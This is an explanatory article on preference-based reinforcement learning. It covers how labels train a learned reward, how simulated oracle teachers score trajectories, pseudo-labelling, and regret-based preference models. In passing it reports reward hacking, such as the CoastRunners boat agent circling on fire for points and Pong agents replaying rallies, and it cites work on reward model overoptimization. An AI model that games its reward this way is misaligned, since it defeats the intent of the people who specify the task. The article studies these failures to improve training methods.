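# Learned reward or environment reward in preference-based reinforcement learning: how trajectories are scored and what that assumes about the simulated human

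## How preference-based reinforcement learning works, and the three jobs a reward can do

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a method of training an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, from judgements about which of two short stretches of its behaviour is better. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At every time step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action; the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that one run produces, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it:

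$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \, r(s_h, a_h)$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, $H$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

The reward alone defines good behaviour, so somebody has to write a reward function that matches what people want. For many tasks this is hard, and mistakes can have serious consequences. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) describes the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent earned the most reward by driving in circles, on fire and hitting other boats, instead of racing. Someone who could not have written a better reward function could still have watched two clips of that agent and picked the one that looked more like racing. Preference-based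 methods rely on this ability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. Most later work follows the form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled the idea up to neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots.

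### The training loop

The agent first runs its policy, which starts out more or less random, in the environment, and the program stores the resulting trajectories. It then cuts segments from them. A segment is a run of consecutive observations and actions, $\sigma = ((o_0, a_0), \ldots, (o_{k-1}, a_{k-1}))$, much shorter than a full trajectory. Christiano and colleagues showed people segments as video clips of one to two seconds. They found that longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame, and that people spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was going on. They chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew linearly with clip length.

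Next the program chooses which pairs of segments to show, either at random or by looking for pairs whose label would be informative. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most. This made performance worse on some tasks in their own tests, whereas Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, found that choosing pairs with uncertain predictions beat random choice on a simulated four-legged robot.

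A teacher then labels each pair. The teacher may be a person, a program that imitates one, or another model. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, judges the movements of a simulated robot arm. The teacher usually chooses among "the left one is better", "the right one is better" and "equally good". Some interfaces add "cannot compare", which discards the pair. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair and labelled several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, less than one per cent of the agent's experience.

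The program fits a reward model, called the learned reward, to the labels collected so far. The model takes an observation and an action and returns a number for that step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on those numbers as if the environment had supplied them.

The loop then starts again with a slightly better policy, new segments and new labels. Because the reward model keeps changing, the scores attached to old experience become outdated. PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm that many later experiments build on, therefore rescores all stored experience every time the reward model changes. An experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) has the same structure. On robot-arm tasks, the teacher labels 50 pairs every 5,000 steps, the reward model trains on all labels so far, and the program rescores the stored experience before the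 policy continues training.

The repetition matters because a better policy reaches situations that the early segments never contained. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the beginning, the learned reward captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and played the same rally over and over. Offline variants have this limitation too, because they fit the reward once, to a fixed set of recorded behaviour. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares such methods using 2,000 labelled pairs.

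### From labels to a learned reward

A label applies to a whole segment, but the policy needs a reward at every step. The partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within a segment, connects the two. For the learned reward $\hat r$ and a segment $A$, it is $\hat R(A) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)$.

To connect partial returns with choices, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model gives each item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and assumes that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as an exponential, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, allows the scores $r_i$ to be any real numbers. With the partial return as the score of a segment, the formula becomes

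$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \hat R(A)}{\exp \hat R(A) + \exp \hat R(B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\hat R(B) - \hat R(A)\big)}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the teacher prefers $A$. Only the gap between the two sums matters. Equal sums give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who will win.

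The program then looks for the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. This amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled pairs:

$$L(\hat r) = - \sum_{(A, B, \mu) \in \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \Big]$$

The label sets the weights $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ to 1 and 0 if the teacher preferred $A$, 0 and 1 if the teacher preferred $B$, and one half each for a tie. A pair adds about 0.05 to the loss if the model gave the preferred segment a probability of 0.95. If the teacher had chosen the other segment, the pair would have added about 3.

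Adding the same constant to the reward of every step does not change the predicted preference between two segments of equal length. The labels therefore cannot fix the zero point of the learned reward, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training on it. A single label also does not show which step in a segment deserved the credit. The model can learn this only by fitting many overlapping pairs at once.

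The formula also assumes that the teacher's mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in total reward grows, but real people sometimes press the wrong button on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which turns a predicted probability $P$ into $0.9P + 0.05$. A deeper assumption is that the teacher compares segments by their total reward. A teacher might instead compare them by regret, meaning how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best available decisions.

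### Labelling, training and grading

Kaufmann and colleagues point to a mismatch in this procedure, which fits the learned reward to predict comparisons but then uses it to train an agent. A reward can do three jobs in one experiment, and the same reward need not do all of them. It can label segments when the teacher is a program that scores them, train the policy, and grade the finished agent when the experimenter runs the policy and adds up the reward it receives.

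In the standard experiment, the tasks come from a benchmark, a public set of simulated problems. Each task has a built-in reward function, the environment reward, which papers also call the true or ground-truth reward. A simulated teacher sums this reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger total. Lee and colleagues call a teacher that always does so an oracle. The policy trains only on the learned reward. The experimenter then evaluates the policy by the environment reward or, on some robot-arm tasks, by success rate. Lee and colleagues also compute a normalised return by dividing an agent's score by that of an agent trained directly on the environment reward.

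That directly trained agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning and serves as the baseline in most papers. Muslimani and Taylor treat it as an upper bound, as does *CLARIFY* (2025). It is an upper bound only by convention, because a learned reward may give credit for good actions sooner, an effect known as reward shaping, and an agent can then learn faster from it than from the original reward.

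| Setting | Who or what labels the segments | What trains the policy | Who or what grades the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Standard simulated experiment | Environment reward, through a simulated teacher | Learned reward | Environment reward |
| (b) Ordinary reinforcement learning, as a baseline | Nobody; there are no labels | Environment reward | Environment reward |
| (c) A separate learned reward plays the human | Gold reward model | A second learned reward, fitted to those labels | Gold reward model |
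| (d) Real use with people | People | Learned reward | People; no environment reward exists |

Setting (c) is common in research on language models, where no benchmark has a built-in reward for a good answer. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) explains that the function behind human preferences is generally unavailable, so another reward model has to stand in for it. The best-known example is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. This model labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models were trained on the labels, and the gold model then scored the policies trained with the smaller models' rewards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

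In settings (a) and (c), one fixed function both produces the labels and grades the agent, so the grade measures exactly what the labels were based on, and anyone can recompute it. With real people there is no such function. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that human approval then serves as both the training signal and the evaluation signal, so the two will tend to fail together. If people cannot see a flaw in a clip, they will neither label against it nor mark the finished agent down for it.

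The word "oracle" can confuse readers because its meaning varies between papers. Kaufmann and colleagues use it for any source of labels, including a person. Christiano and colleagues use it for the simulated teacher, and Cao and colleagues use it for the baseline agent of setting (b), which has no teacher.

### A pair on which the two rewards disagree

Suppose a simulated robot is learning to walk, and each segment is three steps long. In segment A, the robot starts well and then stumbles, earning environment rewards of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0. In segment B, it starts from a standstill and begins to walk, earning 0.0, 0.5 and 0.9. The partial returns are 1.5 for A and 1.4 for B.

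An oracle teacher prefers A and would give the same label if the margin were a hundred times larger. A simulated teacher that samples its choice using the Bradley-Terry formula would pick A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.1})$, about 0.52.

Now suppose that after some rounds of the loop, the learned reward gives A a sum of 1.3 and B a sum of 1.6. The formula yields $1/(1 + e^{0.3})$, a probability of about 0.43 for A, so the learned reward ranks B above A. If the training data include the oracle's label for this pair, the pair adds $-\log 0.43$, about 0.85, to the loss, and the next round of fitting pushes the sum for A up and the sum for B down. But the same parameters must also fit thousands of other pairs, so the learned reward may still rank this pair wrongly. If the teacher never saw the pair, no label directly corrects the mistake.

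The effect of this disagreement depends on which job the learned reward does. A policy trained on it will drift towards behaviour like B. If the environment reward grades the policy, the drift shows up as a small loss of 0.1 over these three steps. If the learned reward also grades the policy, the same drift looks like a gain of 0.3, and the experimenter has no way to notice the error. Using the learned reward to label preferences would be worse still, because B would be labelled as preferred and the next fit would widen the learned reward's incorrect margin in favour of B.

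None of this determines which clip a person would choose. Someone who sees one robot stumble and the other settle into a steady gait could well pick B, even though the environment reward favors A.

### Why train on the learned reward when the environment reward is at hand

In the standard experiment, the environment reward is in the same program as the agent, so training on it directly would be simpler. Experimenters train on the learned reward instead because the experiment is a rehearsal for setting (d), in which nobody can write a reward down. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that their method is meant for this setting. After their benchmark tasks, they trained a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. They had no reward function for a backflip, so they judged the result by watching it and published the videos.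 Without a reward function, an agent has only the learned reward to train on. If the simulated agent trained on the environment reward, the labels would not affect its behaviour, and the experiment would not test learning from preferences.

In a fair test with a simulated human, the environment reward should reach the agent only through the labels, but it easily leaks in other ways. In the usual versions of the robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, and the agent can learn from that alone that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to discover from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid the signals for a lost life and for the end of an episode.

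Some later methods are less strict and give the agent information about its goal that doesn't come from the teacher's labels. Muslimani and Taylor pretrain their reward model on random behaviour, all of it scored at the lowest value the environment reward can take. Cao and colleagues add the learned reward to a rough guess at the task, which may be a formula written by hand or by a language model. Both choices are sensible engineering, and a real user could often do the same.

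Researchers use a simulated teacher for speed and measurement. Lee and colleagues argue that it is difficult to build a standard test on human feedback because nobody has access to a person's reward function, whereas a simulated teacher answers immediately and provides a known reward to measure against. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), attribute the field's reliance on simulated labels to the effort of collecting real ones. The documentation for *Preference Comparisons*, a module in the open-source reward-learning library imitation, lists simulated preferences computed from the environment reward as the default and only source of labels, with human preferences as a possible later addition.

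*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes that simulated feedback makes large-scale tests possible but misses much of what is particular to human feedback. Muslimani and Taylor found that fewer than half of 45 preference learning studies published between 2012 and 2024 had tested their algorithm with people other than the authors. In the rest, all the labels came from a program or from people who already knew what the algorithm was supposed to do.

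## What each scoring rule assumes about the simulated person

In a typical experiment, a simulated teacher could score trajectories with the environment reward, a reward model fitted earlier to human labels, or the reward model the agent is currently learning. Each choice simulates a different kind of person in place of the eventual user.

### The oracle teacher

Anyone who uses an oracle teacher assumes that the person's aim can be expressed as a number for each step, and that a clip's value is the unweighted sum of those numbers.

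The instructions that Christiano and colleagues wrote for their human labellers fit this assumption only in part. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was movement to the right, and the height of the robot's centre only broke ties. A weighted sum can approximate this rule by giving movement a large weight, but it cannot match it exactly, because enough extra height will always outweigh a small shortfall in distance. For Reacher, an arm that must bring its tip close to a target, being near for part of the clip and far for the rest counted as worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. A sum can express this instruction, but only with the right per-step reward. In a two-step clip, if the reward is minus the distance, an arm at distances 0 and 2 ties with an arm at distances 1 and 1, since both sums are −2. If the reward is minus the squared distance, the sums are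 −4 and −2, and the steady arm wins as instructed.

Other instructions pushed people towards the oracle's way of judging. Labellers of Atari games had to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent got into its situation, including how many lives it had left. Without such instructions, people may judge differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence that labels computed from summed rewards do not match human judgements and that regret predicts those judgements better. Regret took too much computation to use in its tasks, so its simulated teacher compares whole trajectories instead of segments, which makes it harder to work out which steps made a trajectory better.

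The plain sum also gives every moment in the clip the same weight. Christiano and colleagues point out that this models a person who does not care when things happen within a segment, and that a discount would have been just as reasonable. Their Atari agents discount by 0.99 per step, so over a 25-step clip the last step counts for about 79 per cent as much as the first. A person may well remember the end of a clip best instead, and Lee and colleagues build one of their imperfect teachers this way.

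An oracle reads the reward from the simulator, which contains quantities that nobody can see in a video. The standard robot tasks penalise large torques (turning forces at the joints), and Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because a person watching the clips could not have judged them. Visibility can also vary from clip to clip. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give two examples: a soccer ball that is barely visible in the frame, and two trajectories so alike that a non-expert can hardly tell them apart. They argue that people err more on such pairs, so mistakes depend on what a clip contains rather than occurring at a uniform rate.

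An oracle also never errs or hesitates. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) notes that reward learning usually assumes a teacher who is optimal, or optimal apart from random noise, although human input is routinely worse than that. Oracles treat ties differently. Lee and colleagues' oracle prefers the first segment only if its reward sum is strictly larger, so it prefers the second when the sums are equal. Christiano and colleagues' oracle reports indifference instead, which matters in Atari games, where often neither clip contains any reward. The teacher in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) declares a tie even when two 25-step sums differ, as long as the difference is less than 12.5, on tasks where a step can earn up to 10.

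Finally, the environment reward stays the same as the agent improves, so using it to score trajectories assumes that the person's priorities don't change either. A person can become stricter without affecting the labels, because labels only compare segments with each other. But someone who at first prefers whichever robot moves at all, and later whichever moves more smoothly, can give contradictory labels that no single reward function fits. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels because the agent's behaviour kept changing, but this would also discard judgements made by an outdated standard.

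### A reward model fitted earlier to human labels

A separate learned reward comes from real human judgements, so it can include quirks that an oracle lacks. For example, Christiano and colleagues' labellers for the racing game Enduro tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and a model fitted to their labels would reproduce that preference.

An experimenter who uses a reward model learned from human labels as the teacher assumes that the original labellers represent the person being simulated. This assumption fails when people's preferences differ. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) collects labels from each user separately and groups users by preference, because one reward would not represent them all. A model fitted to the pooled labels of several groups may describe a compromise that matches no actual person's preferences.

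The reward model also makes mistakes. *PEARL* (2026), a study of language models that tutor students, compared its reward model with the choices of two experienced teachers on 300 randomly chosen pairs of dialogues. The model agreed with the teachers on 82.0 per cent of pairs, so as a simulated teacher it would have given a different label from theirs on nearly one pair in five. Agreement was 94.3 per cent on pairs with a wide margin between the dialogues and only 69.3 per cent on close ones. Some of the disagreement may come from the teachers, who first judged independently and then had to settle their own differences.

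Someone who presses the wrong button will probably press the right one next time, and with enough labels these slips average out. A fixed reward model's mistakes don't, because it gives the same segment the same score every time. If it scores a certain posture too high, it does so in every comparison, and the agent learns the error as if it were part of the task.

Its labels may also get worse as the agent gets better, because the agent reaches behaviour that the original labellers never saw. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, a method for learning from few labels, define a quantity that captures this:

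$$\mathscr{C}(\pi) = \left| \frac{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^{\pi}}\big[r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^{\mu}}\big[r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)\big]} \right|$$

Here $d^{\mu}$ is the distribution of states and actions in the recorded data, $d^{\pi}$ is the distribution that the new policy visits, and the difference in brackets is the reward model's error. A ratio of 1 means that the model is on average as wrong on the new behaviour as on the old, and a ratio of 10 means that it is ten times as wrong. Liu and colleagues use the ratio for the reward that trains the policy, and their bound on how far that policy can fall behind the one that produced the data is proportional to $1 + \mathscr{C}$. The ratio also applies to a learned teacher. Because the errors keep their signs, overrating some states can cancel underrating others and make a poor model look accurate.

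An oracle avoids this problem because the environment reward covers every state the agent can reach. The experiments with a gold reward model avoid it by definition, since they treat every output of the gold model as correct.

### Why the learner's own reward cannot play the human

The remaining candidate is the reward model that the agent is currently learning. It costs nothing and is always available. To see why it fails as a teacher, write $\Delta = \hat R(A) - \hat R(B)$ for the predicted difference in partial return, so that the predicted probability of preferring $A$ is $P = 1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$. Let $y$ be the weight that the label puts on $A$. The loss for this pair is

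$$\ell = -y \log P - (1 - y) \log (1 - P)$$

The derivative of $P$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $P(1-P)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = -y(1 - P) + (1 - y)P = P - y$$

Training moves $\Delta$ against this gradient, so a label changes the reward model only to the extent that it differs from the model's prediction. In the earlier example, the learned reward summed to 1.3 over segment A and 1.6 over segment B, so $\Delta = -0.3$ and $P \approx 0.43$. The following table shows the effect of four possible labels.

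| Label for the pair | $y$ | Gradient $P - y$ | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's label: A is better | 1 | −0.57 | Raises A relative to B |
| Learner's own probability, as a soft label | 0.43 | 0 | None |
| Learner's own choice, drawn at random with probability $P$ | 1 or 0 | 0 on average | Random jitter |
| Learner's own favourite, as a hard label: B is better | 0 | +0.43 | Lowers A relative to B |

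A soft label equal to the prediction gives zero gradient, so the model doesn't change however many pairs the program labels this way. A hard label taken from the prediction does change the model, but always further in the direction it already leaned. If a training step could shift $\Delta$ by exactly the size of the gradient, the oracle's label would move it from −0.3 to about +0.27 and correct the ranking. The learner's own hard label would move it to about −0.73, lowering the model's probability for A from 0.43 to 0.33. The gradient from the learner's own hard label is also largest where the prediction is least certain, with a size close to 0.5 when the predicted probabilities are almost even and close to zero when one is near 1.

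Once the model's parameters are fixed, its self-generated labels do not depend on what the person wants. Two people with opposite tastes would receive identical labels, so the labels cannot help to tell them apart.

### Pseudo-labels

The learner's own predictions still have a legitimate but limited use as a supplement to real labels, known as pseudo-labelling. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) brought this technique to preference-based reinforcement learning. It draws extra pairs of segments from the agent's stored experience and, in each pair, labels the segment that the reward model favours as the preferred one. It keeps a pair only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold $\tau$ of 0.99 or, on some tasks, 0.999. The reward model then trains on the teacher's labels and the remaining pseudo-labels together. For each training batch, SURF draws four times as many unlabelled pairs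 as labelled ones, because the threshold discards many of them.

The gradient formula shows why the threshold has to be so high. A confidence of 0.99 requires a lead of about 4.6 in summed reward, and a pseudo-label on such a pair has a gradient of at most 0.01. A real label that contradicts an equally confident prediction has a gradient of 0.99. Real labels can therefore still correct the model, while each pseudo-label changes it only slightly. Park and colleagues describe the effect of pseudo-labels as entropy minimisation, which pushes the model towards confident predictions on unlabelled pairs. Because all pairs share the same parameters, these small changes can also alter predictions for pairs about which the model is unsure. Pseudo-labelling adds the assumption that confident predictions are mostly right and that a good reward function separates most pairs clearly.

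The assumption often helps. On Window Open, a task in which a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 oracle labels to match an agent trained on the environment reward, while PEBBLE, the algorithm it extends, needed 2,500. Part of the gain came from a separate technique that crops labelled segments at slightly different points and assumes that the teacher's preference stays the same. Park and colleagues found that on a walking task with 100 labels, pseudo-labelling alone improved on PEBBLE, and lowering the threshold to 0.95 hurt performance.

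With very few labels, the model can be confidently wrong. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Luu, Kim and colleagues compared several methods using only ten labelled pairs per task. Compared with using the ten labels alone, SURF raised the success rate on a robot-arm door-opening task from 36.8 to 74.4 per cent, but it cut the score on one Hopper dataset from 36.5 to 9.3, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. They attribute the drop to confirmation bias, in which the model trains on its own early mistakes.

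Later methods try to make the extra labels more reliable. Liu and colleagues train several reward models on 100 real labels and accept a pseudo-label only if the models are confident on average and agree with each other. They prove that if at most a fraction $\eta$ of the pseudo-labels are wrong, and no pair can have a loss above $\Omega$, the errors shift the average loss on the pseudo-labelled pairs by at most $\eta\Omega$. On three robot-hand tasks, their filter raised pseudo-label accuracy only from 85.4 to 87.4 per cent, but without any filter the reward model was less accurate than one trained on the 100 real labels alone.

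The method of Luu and colleagues uses a video model, pretrained on clips of everyday human activity, to turn each segment into a list of numbers that represents what happens in it. The method then matches unlabelled segments to similar labelled ones and copies the preferences across. Because $y$ no longer depends on the learner's own reward, $P - y$ can correct the model as well as harden it. With the same ten labels, this approach reached 84.0 per cent on the door task and a score of 91.1 on the Hopper dataset where SURF had collapsed. However, the copied labels depend on the video model, whose biases can end up in the learned reward. Threshold-based pseudo-labels have also spread to language-model training, as in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025).

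### Help that reaches the agent without a label

Whichever function simulates the human, the agent may also learn about the task from something other than the preference labels, and the experiment will then make the learned reward look better than it is. Episode endings are the clearest example. Suppose a walking robot's episode ends when it falls, and an uninformed reward model gives every step a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 100 for staying upright forever and about 40 for falling after 50 steps, so the agent learns to balance without a single informative label. If the model gave every step −1 instead, the agent would learn to fall as fast as it could. Preference labels cannot fix the zero point of the learned reward, so the outcome would depend on an arbitrary constant.

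Fixed-length episodes remove the problem, because a constant then adds the same amount to every trajectory. This is why Christiano and colleagues removed endings that made episode length vary. A reward model could also infer the reward from the on-screen score, so they blacked out the score in all seven Atari games. They hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro as well.

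In offline learning, an agent trains on a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can do well even when the reward is uninformative. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) replaced the rewards in many standard datasets with zeros or a constant, and on many of them agents did about as well as with the true rewards, or better. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so an agent trained on an expert's recordings ends up imitating the expert. A high score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is good. For this reason, the paper kept only the datasets on which a trivial reward clearly hurt performance. *Listwise Reward Estimation* screens its datasets similarly, by training agents on zero, random and negated rewards.

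A broader objection is that the oracle itself is a form of hidden help. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, argue that relying on a handcrafted reward undermines the original purpose of preference-based reinforcement learning, which was to do without one. They call the simulated teacher a compromise. Their most concrete point concerns the start of training, when nearly every clip shows a failure. In one pair from a button-pressing task, one trajectory drifts upwards with large movements, the other moves back and to the left with small ones, and neither reaches the button. A person could compare them by distance or smoothness but would struggle to say which is better, while the oracle adds up the rewards and always gives an answer.

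To measure the difficulty, Tu and colleagues replaced the oracle with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that read the trajectories as text. Its labels matched the oracle's only 58.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50, and the agent learned poorly. This shows that the comparisons are hard for one small model, which may be a poor guide to people. The measure also treats every disagreement with the handcrafted reward as an error, although there may be no right answer when both attempts failed. Still, an oracle gives clear guidance early in training, when a person can offer the least, so a method that depends on good early labels will look better in simulation than it should.

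### When the teacher and the learner share a model

Simulated teachers also often share the learner's model of how choices are made. In the stochastic version, the teacher samples its choice from the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the environment reward, and the learner fits the same formula. *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) points out that such labels depend on both the reward function and the link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. In principle the learner should be given neither. If the experimenter builds the same link function into the teacher and the learner, the learner only has to find the reward, whereas in real use the person's link function would be unknown.

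Suppose a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and the true gap between two segments is 6. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the person will pick the better segment with probability 0.998, but they pick it only about 95 per cent of the time. A learner that doesn't allow for random answers would infer a gap of about 2.9 from those choices, less than half the true one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their learner assumes a Bradley-Terry teacher and has no information about how the actual teacher errs, and that this can lead to poor inferences.

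The oracle shares fewer assumptions with the learner than the stochastic teacher does, because it never chooses at random. The learner would need an infinite reward gap to match a teacher that is always certain, so it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its rewards. Park and colleagues prevent this by limiting each output to between −1 and 1. But both the oracle and the learner still score a segment as the sum of its step rewards, and this is the assumption that real people are most likely to violate.

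An easy teacher is still useful for locating faults. If an agent fails even though its labels are correct and follow the model it assumes, the experimenter can rule out the labeller and look for the fault in exploration, the reward model or policy training. Lee and colleagues extend this reasoning to imperfect teachers by changing one flaw at a time, so that they can trace a drop in performance to that flaw.

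The reply holds only if an oracle is the easier teacher, which is not always true. Luu and colleagues used oracle labels on all their simulated tasks except the Hopper dataset on which SURF collapsed. On that dataset, the methods they compared learned little even from many oracle labels, so they switched to labels from people. An experimenter who used only the oracle there would have blamed the algorithms for a failure that depended on the teacher.

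## Theory: what labels based on reward and labels based on regret can reveal

The oracle teacher and the usual learner both score a segment by adding up its rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people instead judge how good the decisions in a segment were. Whether people do this is an empirical question, but much of the paper consists of proofs about what a learner could find out from such judgements.

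### Regret and optimal advantage

The argument needs a way to put a number on the quality of a decision. The optimal value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the return an agent can expect from that state if it makes the best available decision at every step from then on. The optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then acts optimally. Their difference is the optimal advantage:

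$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The optimal advantage is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment $\sigma$ is the negated sum of the optimal advantages of its actions:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

A segment that contains only optimal actions has a regret of 0, and every mistake adds to the total. The regret preference model puts this number into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the partial return, with the sign reversed because less regret is better:

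$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_1) - \text{regret}(\sigma_2)\big)}$$

If the environment is deterministic, so that an action always has the same effect in the same state, the values of the intermediate states cancel out. For a segment that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_k$, this leaves

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big)$$

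Regret includes the partial return, but it also depends on how good the agent's position was at the start and end.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent on a grid that receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both return −2, so an oracle teacher rates the two segments equally. Suppose both start five steps from the goal, where the optimal value is −5. The first segment ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore gives the first segment a preference probability of about 0.98.

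In their other example, the partial return wrongly favours a clip of a car about to crash over a clip of a car that escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, so it has lost no reward, while the second has lost a little. Suppose that a scrape loses 1 unit of reward and a crash loses 100, and that the escaping car could not have avoided the scrape. The speeding car's regret is then 100, because it went from a safe position to a certain crash, and the escaping car's is 0, because it did the best it could.

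Labeling by regret could also reverse the oracle's label for the two walking robots in the earlier example, where the robot that stumbled had a partial return only 0.1 higher. With deterministic dynamics, the steady walker has the lower regret if its change in state value from start to finish exceeds the other robot's by more than 0.1.

The two ways of scoring agree in the special case where two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. The starting values are then equal and the final values are zero, so only the partial returns can differ. The two disagree most in tasks where the reward stays constant until the outcome arrives, such as chess, football or a race to a goal. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, give the example of a task with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Two segments that both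 miss the goal have the same partial return even if one approached it and the other moved away, but regret ranks them. A regret-based teacher can therefore identify the better attempt even early in training, when nearly every clip shows a failure.

### The simulated person becomes an expert

A regret-based teacher still relies on the environment reward, but it also needs the optimal value function under that reward, which gives the expected return from each state if the agent acts optimally from there on. It therefore simulates a human who has already mastered the task. An oracle teacher uses only the reward of each step and has no information about what happens after the clip ends.

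In a small grid world, a program can compute the optimal values by working backwards from the end of the task. On harder tasks, the experimenter has to train an agent first. Hejna and colleagues trained one on each of six robot-arm tasks until it succeeded every time, then used its value estimates to score segments. To get good labels, they also had to make the goal's position visible to the agent. Their benchmark, Meta-World, hides it by default, and earlier experiments had moved the goal around while keeping it hidden, which made the reward look random. Training an agent first is practical in a simulation, where the experimenter can solve the task in advance to imitate a person who understands it, but the agent can't be trained this way if the task has no reward function.

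### What it means for labels to identify the right behaviour

Knox and colleagues compare the two kinds of label by asking whether the preference model behind each is identifiable. Suppose a teacher labels every possible pair of segments of some fixed length, infinitely many times each. The teacher's preference model is identifiable if any reward function and discount factor that fit these labels as well as possible have the same optimal policies as the ones that produced them. Otherwise, even a perfect learner with unlimited data can end up with the wrong behaviour, because the labels do not contain the information it needs.

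They prove that regret labels contain enough information to recover an optimal policy. Segments with only optimal actions have zero regret, and all others have more, so the optimal segments share the top rank when segments are ranked by regret. Any reward function that fits the labels perfectly must reproduce this ranking. Since every segment appears in the data, the top rank contains every optimal action in every state, which is enough to construct an optimal policy. The proof covers a teacher that always picks the segment with less regret, and also one that makes random mistakes, as long as it picks the better segment more than half the time and splits evenly on ties.

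The guarantee concerns the optimal policies of one environment. Many reward functions share those policies, so the learner may recover one that would lead to different behaviour if the environment changed. The guarantee also assumes that the learner fits the labels with the regret model and has unlimited data.

Hejna and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong with fewer data. An agent has a single state and three actions, and the labels compare only the first two, each of which is preferred half the time. A policy that picks each of these half the time fits the labels perfectly, but so does a policy that picks each of them 10 per cent of the time and the third action, which appears in none of the labels, 80 per cent of the time.

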